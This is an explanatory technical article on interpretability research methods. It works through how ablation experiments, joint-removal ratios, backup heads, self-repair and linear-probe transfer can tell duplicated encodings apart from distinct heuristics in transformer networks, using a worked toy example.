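# Testing whether redundant neural network components share one representation or encode distinct heuristics

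## Why one ablation result fits two explanations

A neural network is redundant when researchers can remove its parts one after another and lose only a little performance each time. At least two arrangements produce this pattern. The parts may hold copies of the same information, so the remaining copies still supply it after one is removed. Or each part may apply a different partial rule that helps with some inputs, so each removal lowers performance only on the inputs that depended on that rule. Interpretability researchers have several tests for distinguishing the two. Most examine the numbers inside the network as well as its performance, because performance after a removal can be the same under both arrangements.

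### Components, writes and ablation

The networks studied here are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (pieces of words, moves in a game, genes in a cell) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information between token positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, built from units called neurons, transforms the vector at each position. "Component" here means a head, a neuron, an MLP block or an entire layer.

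A component leaves the existing vector in place and adds a vector of its own. The running sum is the residual stream, and the vector that one component adds on a given input is its write. With n components the stream ends up as

h(x) = h₀(x) + w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x)

where x is the input, h₀ is the vector the network starts with and wᵢ is the write of component i. Later components read from this sum. In the simplest case, reading is a dot product: the component multiplies the stream by a fixed vector and responds to how far the stream points that way.

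Because the writes add up, a researcher can remove one and leave the others in place, which is called ablation. Zero ablation replaces a write with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average write over many inputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) points out that using the average lowers the risk of putting the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. A third kind substitutes the activation from a slightly altered input that has a different correct answer.

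Ablation measures whether performance depends on a component, but it doesn't show what information the component's output contains. To find that out, researchers often train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from activations. A successful probe shows that a dot product can extract the property from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that property.

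### What removal experiments found

Much of the discussion of redundant heads goes back to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). They took a translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer and zeroed its heads one at a time. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, which processes the source sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and 4 of those removals improved it. They then removed heads cumulatively, least important first, and could cut about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of those in the language model BERT, before performance dropped noticeably. Beyond that point it fell sharply.

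Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model" because removing any one of them barely changed the model's score. That could happen because other heads hold the same information, or because the head applies a rule that few of the test sentences need. A second result is ambiguous in the same way. In a smaller translation model, during the first two passes through the training data, quality fell linearly as they removed more heads. They reasonably took this to mean that the heads were about equally important at that stage, but heads could be equally important either because they are copies of each other or because they apply different rules that are needed equally often.

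Later work has not removed the ambiguity. In their review, Kadem and Zheng describe heads as both specialized and redundant. They warn that removing one component at a time is misleading when two perform the same function, because removing either one does little and so both look unimportant, while removing both does a lot of damage.

### Content and direction

In a duplicated encoding, more than one component holds the same information about the same inputs. A heuristic is a partial rule that helps on some inputs, or that narrows the answer without determining it. For example, a rule that determines whether a sum is odd or even narrows the answer by eliminating half the candidates.

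Whether two components are duplicates is a question about content, meaning the information about each input that a write carries. Direction is a separate matter: it is where in the space of activations the write puts that information. For a write that varies along a single line, the two come apart neatly:

wᵢ(x) = aᵢ(x) · uᵢ

Here the content aᵢ(x) is a number that varies with the input, and the direction uᵢ is a fixed unit vector. A real head's output varies along many directions at once, so in practice we compare heads on a chosen property. Two heads can carry the same information about grammatical number and have nothing else in common.

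Content and direction vary independently, which gives four cases. Suppose two heads help a language model keep track of whether a subject is plural.

- **Same content, same direction.** Both heads register plurality in every sentence and push the residual stream the same way. A later component that reads this direction benefits from either.
- **Same content, different directions.** Both register plurality in every sentence, but each along its own axis. A later component that reads only one axis gets nothing from the other head.
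- **Different content, same direction.** One head responds to words like "these" and the other to noun endings, in different sentences, and both push along a single plural axis.
- **Different content, different directions.** Each head responds to its own cue and writes along its own axis.

The distinction matters in practice because some tests compare directions and others compare content. A test of directions can find a perfect match between two heads that are informative about entirely different sentences. Heads with orthogonal directions can still match perfectly on a test of content.

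### A toy network with four components

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how much we can learn from an ablation curve. Its task is to recover a label y. The inputs fall into four groups of equal size, and within each group y is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. Four components write to the residual stream, and the network adds up their evidence for the correct label.

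In the copy version, every component adds 1 unit of evidence for y on every input. In the heuristic version, component 1 adds 4 units on inputs from group 1 and none on other inputs, component 2 does the same for group 2, and so on. In both versions, the intact network has 4 units of evidence on every input.

Each input has a difficulty threshold of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, and the four thresholds are equally common in every group. If the total evidence exceeds the threshold, the network answers correctly. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time.

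Each version can send its evidence along one common direction u, or along four directions u₁ to u₄ at right angles to one another. In the second case the network reads the stream with the sum of the four vectors, so that every component counts equally. That makes four networks:

| Network | Write of component i | Vector the network reads with |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, common direction | y·u on every input | u |
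| Copies, orthogonal directions | y·uᵢ on every input | u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ |
| Heuristics, common direction | 4y·u on group i, zero elsewhere | u |
| Heuristics, orthogonal directions | 4y·uᵢ on group i, zero elsewhere | u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ |

In the copy version, removing component 1 lowers the evidence from 4 to 3 on every input. This still exceeds the thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the network answers three quarters of the inputs correctly. It guesses on the remaining quarter and gets half of those right, for an accuracy of 75 + 12.5 = 87.5%. In the heuristic version, removing component 1 eliminates all the evidence for group 1 and leaves the other groups unchanged. The network answers the other three groups perfectly and guesses on group 1, so its accuracy is also 87.5%.

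The match continues at every step:

| Components removed | Evidence per input, copies | Evidence per input, heuristics | Mean evidence, both | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 everywhere | 4 everywhere | 4 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 everywhere | 0 on one group, 4 on three | 3 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 2 everywhere | 0 on two groups, 4 on two | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 everywhere | 0 on three groups, 4 on one | 1 | 62.5% |
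| 4 | 0 everywhere | 0 everywhere | 0 | 50% |

The result doesn't depend on the order of removal or on whether the components write along a common direction or orthogonal ones, because the network uses only the total. Mean ablation is equivalent to zero ablation here because the label is balanced, which makes each component's average write zero.

The match depends on averaging accuracy over all inputs. Removing component 1 lowers accuracy to 87.5% in every group in the copy version, but in the heuristic version it lowers group 1 to 50% and leaves the other groups at 100%. Someone who did not know the groups could still tell the versions apart by listing the inputs on which the network starts guessing after each removal. In the copy version, every removal gives the same list, the inputs with threshold 3.5, while in the heuristic version the four lists do not overlap.

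This is a useful clue about content and worth checking before trying anything more elaborate, but it is less clear in trained networks. Copies of unequal strength produce lists of unequal length, heuristics that cover some of the same inputs produce overlapping lists, and the surviving components may change their writes in ways that offset the loss (self-repair). The lists also contain no information about direction.

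### Why joint removals do not settle it

A next step is to remove both components together and compare the damage with the sum of the losses from removing each alone. The effects are additive if the joint damage equals the sum, subadditive if it is smaller, and superadditive, or synergistic, if it is larger. Subadditive damage does not necessarily mean the components are copies, although one might expect removing two components with the same information to do less damage than the sum.

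The toy network already gives reason for doubt, because the same copies can produce additive, superadditive or subadditive damage depending on how much evidence the network needs before it answers. With the original inputs, both versions lose 12.5 points per removal, which is exactly additive. Changing only the difficulty of the inputs changes the result for the copy version. If every threshold is 0.5, it loses nothing until the last component is removed and then loses 50 points at once, which is superadditive. If every threshold is 3.5, it loses all 50 points at the first removal and nothing after that, which is subadditive.

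In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe these combinations as logic gates, whose inputs are the connections from other components into a receiving component. An AND gate requires all its inputs, an OR gate requires only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. The researchers tested this classification on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that mention two people and stop just before one of their names should appear. Removing one connection into an AND gate changed the output about as much as removing two. Removing one connection into an OR gate changed little. In ADDER gates, removing a second connection clearly added to the effect of removing the first.

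In those sentences, almost all inputs to OR gates came from components that an earlier study had assigned the same function, while inputs to AND gates typically came from components with different functions. This somewhat supports treating interchangeable components as duplicates, but a label such as "promotes the correct name" is coarse, and two heads could both fit it while using different cues.

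In an AND gate, removing either input does all the possible damage, so the joint loss is half the sum of the separate losses. This is strongly subadditive, even though the inputs tend to do different jobs. In an OR gate, each separate loss is close to zero and the joint loss is large. Plain backup copies therefore produce superadditive damage, the opposite of what we would expect if subadditive damage were a sign of redundancy.

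A recent study of a biological model shows how much can hang on this. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity readings from about 100 million individual cells. He removed features where other researchers remove heads or neurons. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the residual stream as a combination of a few active features, in this case 32 at a time out of 4,608. Kendiukhov switches features off and records how features in a later layer respond. His redundancy ratio for two features A and B is

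R = d(A and B together) / (d(A) + d(B))

where d is the size of the effect on a later feature. A ratio of 1 means additive effects. For 20 pairs of features associated with the same biological pathway, he reports a median ratio of 0.74 and no case of synergy. He went on to remove features in threes, using 8 triplets and 200 cells for each condition. The average ratio for triplets from a single pathway was 0.59. Of 5,000 effects on later features, 4,703 were subadditive, 290 additive and 7 superadditive. Kendiukhov's interpretation is that the model spreads pathway information over many features and that "each carries a redundant copy".

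The ratios are also consistent with some features feeding others. Each triplet contains one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, and the pairs inside these triplets have average ratios between 0.72 and 0.78. Suppose A comes before B and contributes 0.5 units to the target directly and 0.35 through B, and B's total contribution is 0.5. Removing A reduces the target by 0.85, removing B reduces it by 0.5, and removing both reduces it by 1.0. The ratio is 1.0 / 1.35, or 0.74. In this example, B may be computing something new from A's output, without any information being present twice.

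The companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), gives direct evidence of such chains in Geneformer. Kendiukhov removed single features and found that 80.1% of the significant effects were decreases in later features. One DNA-damage feature in layer 0 drives another in layer 5, which drives a cell-division feature in layer 17. Removing only the layer 0 feature also affects the layer 17 feature. Because most of the significant effects were decreases, Kendiukhov infers that features hold necessary rather than redundant information. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the other paper's claim that the features are redundant copies.

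The lack of synergy, or superadditive damage, counts against backup copies, where either feature would have been enough. Kendiukhov instead infers from it that the model has no gates that need several features of a pathway at once, but those are AND gates, and removing their inputs causes subadditive damage.

One of the eight triplets mixed two pathways, DNA damage and cell division. If low ratios came from copies of pathway information, this triplet should have had a higher ratio than the others. Its ratio was 0.56, slightly below the single-pathway average. One triplet is weak evidence, and the two processes are closely linked biologically, but the result does not favour the copy interpretation.

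The effect measure may also account for part of the pattern. The studies express effects as Cohen's d, a mean change divided by a standard deviation. *Causal Circuit Tracing* keeps a running mean and variance of the change in each later feature across cells. If the divisor is the standard deviation of those changes, the measure is not additive even when the changes are. For example, if two features have additive effects that vary independently across cells, each with mean m and standard deviation s, removing both gives a mean change of 2m with a standard deviation of √2·s. The joint effect is then √2·m/s, while the separate effects sum to 2m/s. The ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71, even though the features do not overlap. For three such features it is 1/√3, or 0.58. These values are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. The resemblance could be a coincidence, since it depends on which standard deviation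 was used and how the effects vary together, but anyone using the ratios as evidence of copying would first have to rule out this explanation.

### What depends on the answer

Whether redundant components are copies or distinct heuristics matters for a larger claim, that some networks have a unified world model. Such a network would keep one internal encoding of a situation, such as the position of the pieces on a game board, and its various computations would all use that encoding. Researchers have debated whether this is true of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A similar question arises for language models that do arithmetic, where a collection of heuristics might look like a general method.

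A gradual ablation curve suggests that the information is available in many places, but it doesn't show that the network has a world model, because the heuristic version of the toy network produces the same curve. The heuristic version's components cover only four groups, so on inputs from a fifth group none of them writes anything and the network's output is a guess. The copy version may also fail on those inputs if whatever computes y breaks down on unfamiliar inputs, but its components aren't limited to particular groups.

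The arrangement also determines what it takes to monitor or edit the network. Changing the label in the copy version requires changing all four copies or finding a direction they share. In the heuristic version, changing one component is enough if the input's group is known, but a probe on that component doesn't work for the other groups.

Knowing whether the components are copies or heuristics is not enough to tell whether a network has a world model. A network can hold four copies of a crude cue, and heuristics can together produce a complete encoding of the label. In both common-direction networks, the four writes add up to 4y·u on every input. Each component in the heuristic version has only a partial rule, but the residual stream after all four encodes the label completely. A claim that a network has one unified encoding therefore has to specify whether it is about the individual writes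 or their sum.

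## Which activations to compare

The choice of which activations to record can determine the result of a comparison. Two layers look alike if the recordings include everything that earlier layers wrote. A difference in output scale can make two heads look different even when they carry the same information. Some components write almost nothing until another component is removed, so recordings of the intact network may not show what they can do.

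### Full states and component writes

Let x_L be the residual stream entering layer L, and let update_L be the sum of everything that the layer's heads and MLP block write. The next layer then receives

x_(L+1) = x_L + update_L

The later state is the earlier state, x_L, plus the layer's update, so the two are similar even when the update is unrelated to x_L. If the update is at right angles to x_L and 0.3 times as long, the cosine similarity between the two states is 1/√1.09, or about 0.96. After ten such updates, all at right angles to one another, the similarity to x_L is still 1/√1.9, or about 0.73.

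Probes have the same problem. If a probe reads plurality with a vector p, its output on the later state is p·x_L + p·update_L. When the layer writes nothing along p, the second term is zero and the probe works as well as it did on x_L. This could be mistaken for two layers encoding plurality the same way, when in fact the layer did not change the existing encoding.

Subtracting x_L from x_(L+1) leaves only what the layer added. To test for duplication, it is therefore better to compare what each component writes. Full states are still the right choice for testing what information is available to later components.

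For an attention head, the write at token position t is

w(t) = W_O · Σₛ A(t,s) · W_V · x̂ₛ

Here x̂ₛ is the normalised stream at position s, W_V turns it into a value vector, A(t,s) is the attention weight from position t to position s, and the output matrix W_O maps the weighted sum of values back into the residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) combines the two matrices into one, W_O·W_V, which determines how the head transforms whatever it attends to. Two heads with identical matrices can still write different content if they attend to different tokens.

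The recording needs to come after W_O because before that step the vector uses coordinates specific to that head. Multiplying W_V by an invertible matrix M and W_O by its inverse can change every number in the intermediate vector without changing what the head writes to the residual stream, so comparing two heads coordinate by coordinate before W_O is meaningless.

Comparing components' writes doesn't remove every dependence between them. Two heads' writes may agree because the later head reads the earlier head's write and passes the information on. Ablating the earlier head shows whether the later one still has the information.

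### Scale and normalisation

Suppose one attention head's output, projected onto a plural axis, is 1 for singular subjects and 3 for plural ones, while another head's is 5 and 15. Both separate the two cases perfectly. But a probe trained on the first head with a threshold of 2 labels everything from the second head plural, so it gets half the answers right on balanced data. Subtracting each head's mean and dividing by its overall spread fixes this. Dividing each coordinate of the output by its own spread also changes the angles between directions, so it should not come before a test that measures those angles.

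Normalisation inside the network complicates the choice of scale. Before a component reads the residual stream, most transformers divide it by a factor σ proportional to the length of the stream vector. This step is called LayerNorm or, in a simpler form, RMSNorm. The same write counts for one fifth as much when σ is 10 as when it is 2. To compare how strongly two writes affect a later component, researchers should divide both by the σ applied at that component's input. To compare content alone, they can standardise each component's activations separately.

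Transformers normalise each token position separately. Many convolutional networks instead compute normalisation statistics along the whole sequence, and *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) shows that this gives every position a summary of all the others. In those networks, an activation recorded at one position also reflects the rest of the sequence, and ablating a block removes the shared summary too. Removing blocks that contained layers that normalise this way overstated the blocks' contribution 8.3-fold on simulated genomes and 16.1-fold on real ones, compared with retraining the network without those blocks.

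### Components that respond to a removal

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and researchers measure performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Wang and colleagues found three name-mover heads that attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When they mean-ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

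They then searched the ablated network for the heads with the largest direct influence on the output and called the top eight "backup name movers". Before the ablation, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of John, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Half of the heads that filled in had therefore been applying other rules in the intact network.

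Wang and colleagues suspected that redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled out dropout as a necessary cause by finding similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on a different prompt (resample ablation). After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect.

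Around the middle layers, changes in later components restored roughly 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect (what its output adds to the answer's logit without passing through later components) explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. These figures do not measure the share of information held in duplicate, because part of the compensation came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's logit and lower it less when the attention layer no longer promotes that answer. At layer 23, these blocks supplied almost all of the compensation.

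*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The remaining 0.7x counts as self-repair, even though no other component holds the missing information.

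Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in several model families on general text, using

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 goes and the logit falls by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5, or 0.3. The amount varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original effect, and it was usually incomplete.

Some of it came from normalisation alone. If S and S′ are the final normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and no other component changes its write, then

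Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factors fixed.

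They also found that the backup name movers sometimes move names on more general text without any ablation. On the original sentences, these heads start moving names if they receive the residual stream that the name movers read. This is good evidence that both groups can perform the same operation in response to the same signal. The name movers usually act first and remove that signal.

### Why recordings of the intact network can miss a backup

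Consider three components, of which A supplies the label y and B supplies it only if A has not.

| Component | Write in the intact network | Write after ablating A |
|---|---|---|
| A | y·u | 0 |
| B, a backup | 0 | y·u |
| C, irrelevant | 0 | 0 |

In the intact network, B and C write identical outputs. A probe on either is right half the time, and a similarity measure shows nothing in common between A and B. More data would not distinguish B from C, because they differ only once A is removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when ablated alone.

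Their method measures how much each head's ablation changes the output, first with a chosen primary set S in place and then with S removed. A head's score is the growth in that effect:

score(u) = effect of ablating u without S − effect of ablating u with S

With the three name movers as S, the score ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, or 98.3% with the normalisation factors held fixed. The best score based only on the intact network reached 66.5%, where chance is 50%. Removing other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, gave only about 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve cases in four groups of heads, the score's average rank agreement with directly measured repair was only 0.12, although it was positive in eleven of them.

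A high score shows that a head has become important, but not what it writes. To compare what components write, researchers can record every component's output on the same inputs twice, once with A intact and once with A ablated, holding the normalisation factors fixed in the ablated run. They then compare B's output from the ablated run with A's output from the intact run. A match shows that B can supply A's information when A is missing, but doesn't establish that both hold it during normal use.

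Real backups may rarely be as silent as B in the table. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads already contributed +0.57 to the logit difference in the intact network, and +1.68 after the ablation. The overall difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that nothing switches on at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and varied the signal in the one or two neurons that carried most of the answer. At a dose λ of +1 the neurons are intact, at 0 they no longer distinguish true from false, and at −1 they have their values from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

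E(λ) = own + γ·λ

If *own* is 0.5 and γ is −0.4, the component contributes 0.1 in the intact network, 0.5 when the signal is removed and 0.9 when it is reversed. The contribution of a component that switched on would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 weight directions that the neurons could influence, 68 had a reliably nonzero slope, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the values at two intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

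This account plausibly explains much apparent self-repair, but it rests mainly on one true-or-false task at a single answer position, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation. This may not conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for its opposite need not. Whichever account is right, the backup's contribution is small or negative in the intact network and larger after the ablation, so it is worth recording both conditions.

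### The hidden-equivalent test

Recording under ablation works best when researchers already suspect a particular backup. A test based on parameter decomposition looks for any substitute outside a proposed circuit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains decomposition methods, which split a network's weights into parts that sum to the original weights, aiming for very few parts to be necessary and sufficient on any input. If two mechanisms do the same job, this preference for few parts can lead the method to reproduce the output with one and leave the other out.

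Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only what a chosen set of inputs needs and put all other weights into a catch-all part. To check for missing duplicates, they remove one active part X from the full model and then from the bare circuit, which contains only the active parts. In each case they calculate

damage = KL(original ‖ network without X) − KL(original ‖ network)

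averaged over the inputs on which X is active. KL divergence measures how far one set of output probabilities departs from another. If X has a hidden equivalent, removing X should do little in the full model and much more in the bare circuit. They flagged parts with damage below 0.1 in the former and above 0.2 in the latter.

The test was tried on a toy transformer that copies a number between 1 and 15 to the next position. The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a projection that every answer must pass through. During training, each attention layer's contribution was dropped with probability 0.4, but at least one was always kept, so each layer learned to do the copying alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention parts, and the test flagged many of the parts the decomposition did find as having an equivalent in the catch-all. The test also gave preliminary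 signs of missing duplicates in a circuit for CSS, a language for styling web pages, but none in a circuit that completes two common lines of Python.

The result is valid only if removing X does almost no damage to the full model but measurable damage to the bare circuit. Without damage to the circuit, there is nothing to compare. If removal does more than slight damage to the full model, the model's behaviour breaks down and the two divergences are no longer comparable. In the Python case, removals often did more damage in the full model than in the circuit. Few parts meet both conditions, and a part whose backup restores only 70% of its effect would probably fail the full-model condition. A flagged part has a substitute on the tested inputs, but the substitute may reach the same answer from a different cue.

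### Inputs, positions and splits

The input set has to include cases where copies and heuristics would differ. Wang and colleagues note that redundancy is more likely to appear on a narrow slice of a model's training data, since two rules with different uses can coincide there. A narrow set can also hide an ability that components share. The backup name movers, for example, move names on general text.

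Matched pairs help isolate the property under study. Ahmad and colleagues made each false statement by replacing only the final attribute of a true one with another of the same type. They kept only the pairs that the intact model classified correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. A comparison across conditions should filter pairs using only the intact model's answers, so that both conditions cover the same inputs.

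Components also have to be active at the positions where they are recorded. In the name task, some heads detect the repeated name at its second mention, while the name movers act at the last word. Recording both groups at the last word would compare active heads with mostly inactive ones. It is better to record each head where it is active and match the outputs by sentence. For mean ablation, Wang and colleagues averaged within each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

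The data should be split into training and held-out sets by whole sentence, fact or game rather than by token, since tokens from one source share much of their context. Ahmad and colleagues kept each fact within a single split when training one of their interventions. Gong and colleagues scored heads on one set of prompts and measured repair on another, which prevents chance features of the selection prompts from inflating the agreement. The intact and ablated recordings of a sentence should also go on the same side of the split, and the means and scales used for standardising should come from the training set alone.

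## Transferring probes between layers and heads

A linear probe trained on one component can be applied to another component's writes. If the probe still works, both components carry the property in a form that a single dot product can extract. Direct transfer applies the probe unchanged. Aligned transfer first fits a linear map from one component's writes to the other's. The two methods test different things, and each can give a misleading match.

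### Filling in the transfer matrix

For a set of components, direct transfer takes four steps:

1. Record every component's write on the same inputs, and divide the inputs into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train one probe per component on the training set. Probe i has a weight vector pᵢ and an offset bᵢ, and its score on a write w is pᵢ·w + bᵢ.
3. Apply every probe to every component's held-out writes. The entry T(i,j) is the accuracy of probe i on component j.
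4. Compare each entry with chance and with T(j,j), the own-probe accuracy of component j.

Own-probe accuracy is the ceiling because a borrowed probe can't be expected to find more than a probe trained on the component itself. A convenient summary is the share of the attainable accuracy that survives:

kept(i,j) = (T(i,j) − chance) / (T(j,j) − chance)

If chance is 50%, component j's own probe reaches 90%, and probe i reaches 70% on component j, then probe i keeps half of the own probe's accuracy above chance. This ratio is meaningless when the own probe is close to chance.

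The matrix is usually not symmetric. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers while it plays different personas. Its matrix compares personas at one layer rather than components, but it shows how large the asymmetry can be. Across 21 pairs of personas, the correlations for the two directions of transfer differed by a median of 0.19 and a maximum of 0.45. The probe for a "contrarian" persona transferred best, although it predicted its own persona least accurately. Both T(i,j) and T(j,i) are therefore worth reporting.

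Chance can also be too low a baseline. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four language models and measured them by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 by chance). A classifier given only the prompt's characters scored 0.728, while the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. The gap was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. A probe could transfer between two components well above chance just because both respond to alarming words. Tsatsos reduced this risk by always testing on a type of prompt missing from the training data. Reporting a text-only baseline beside the matrix shows how much of the risk remains.

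### Direct transfer in the toy network

In the copy version with a common direction, component 1's probe learns to read u. Component 2 writes y·u on every input, so that probe's accuracy on component 2, T(1,2), is 100%, the same as component 2's own-probe accuracy.

In the heuristic version with a common direction, component 1's probe learns u from group 1. When applied to component 2, which writes only on group 2, this probe correctly classifies all of group 2 and half of the examples in the other three groups, for an accuracy of 25 + 37.5 = 62.5%. Component 2's own probe does no better, because component 2 writes nothing on the other three groups.

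Transfer matches the ceiling in both versions, even though no two heuristic components write on the same input. A match therefore shows that components share a direction, but doesn't show that they encode the same content. The lower ceiling in the heuristic version doesn't reliably indicate heuristics either, because four copies of a noisy signal that is right on 62.5% of inputs would produce exactly the same matrix.

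Orthogonal directions cause the opposite error. If component 1 writes y·u₁ and component 2 writes y·u₂, the dot product of probe 1 with each of component 2's writes is zero. The probe therefore gives the same answer every time, and direct transfer is at chance even though the components are perfect duplicates.

### Thresholds, scales and weights

Direct transfer can also fail between components that share a direction if their outputs differ in level or scale. The remedy is to report both accuracy with the original threshold and a measure, such as AUC, that depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.

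Tsatsos's results show why both matter. He transferred the probes to distilled versions of the four models, made by fine-tuning them on text written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The probes ranked the second prompt set about as well as before, with AUC changing by between −0.015 and +0.042. But at the original threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% of harmless but alarming prompts, up from 29% to 42% in the original models.

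AUC has its own distortion, because it is compressed near the top. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the distance between the class averages, in units of that spread, is

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.90 gives d′ = 1.81, and 0.93 gives 2.09. A transferred probe at 0.90 on a component whose own probe reaches 0.93 has lost 13% of the separation between the classes, although the AUC fell by only 0.03.

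A tempting shortcut is to skip the transfer and compare the probes' weight vectors. This can badly understate agreement. The class-difference direction is the vector from the average activation of one class to the average of the other. Logistic regression, the usual probe for a yes-or-no property, doesn't simply return that direction. It also tilts its weights to cancel noise. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to

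Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages.

Suppose the class averages in components i and j differ by 2 units along the first coordinate and not at all along the second. In both components, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on the second. In component i the two noises are independent, so the best probe weights are proportional to (1, 0). In component j they have a correlation of 0.9, so the probe can use the second coordinate to subtract noise from the first, and the best weights are proportional to (0.1, −0.9). The cosine between the two weight vectors is only 0.11, although the class-difference directions are identical.

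Direct transfer shows more agreement than the cosine does, but each probe is less accurate on the other component than that component's ceiling. Component i's probe is 84% accurate on component j, whose own probe is 99% accurate. Component j's probe is 77% accurate on component i, where the ceiling is 84%.

In trained models, too, probes with very different weights can make related predictions. The weight vectors of Gilg and colleagues' persona probes had an average cosine of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31, yet the probes' predictions correlated with the other personas' preferences at about 0.44 on average. Training data also affects the weights. When Gilg and colleagues left out one of their five sources of tasks and retrained the probe at the same layer, its cosine with the original ranged from 0.705 to 0.959. A cosine of 0.7 between probes from two layers is therefore no evidence that the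 layers encode the property differently.

The cosine between two directions also depends on how the activations are scaled. Tsatsos found that, for one model, cosines between class-difference directions in raw activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the data, because a few very large coordinates dominated them. Dividing both models' activations by the same set of standard deviations made the cosines stable.

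### How transfer depends on alignment

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for the error of a transferred probe. In their setting a network sees squares and circles that are either red or blue. Let u_red be the vector from the average activation for red circles to the average for red squares, and u_blue the same for blue shapes. Their alignment score α is the cosine between these two vectors. For a probe that distinguishes shapes along u_red and is tested on blue shapes, the error is approximately

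error ≈ Φ(−α · ‖u_blue‖ / 2σ_blue)

where σ_blue is the spread of the blue activations' scores along the probe. Suppose the blue class averages are four spreads apart, so that ‖u_blue‖/2σ_blue = 2:

| α | Meaning | Accuracy on blue shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared direction | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | Partly shared | 84.1% |
| 0 | Orthogonal | 50% |
| −0.5 | Partly reversed | 15.9% |

Accuracy far below chance means the target carries the property with its sign flipped, so reversing the probe would recover it.

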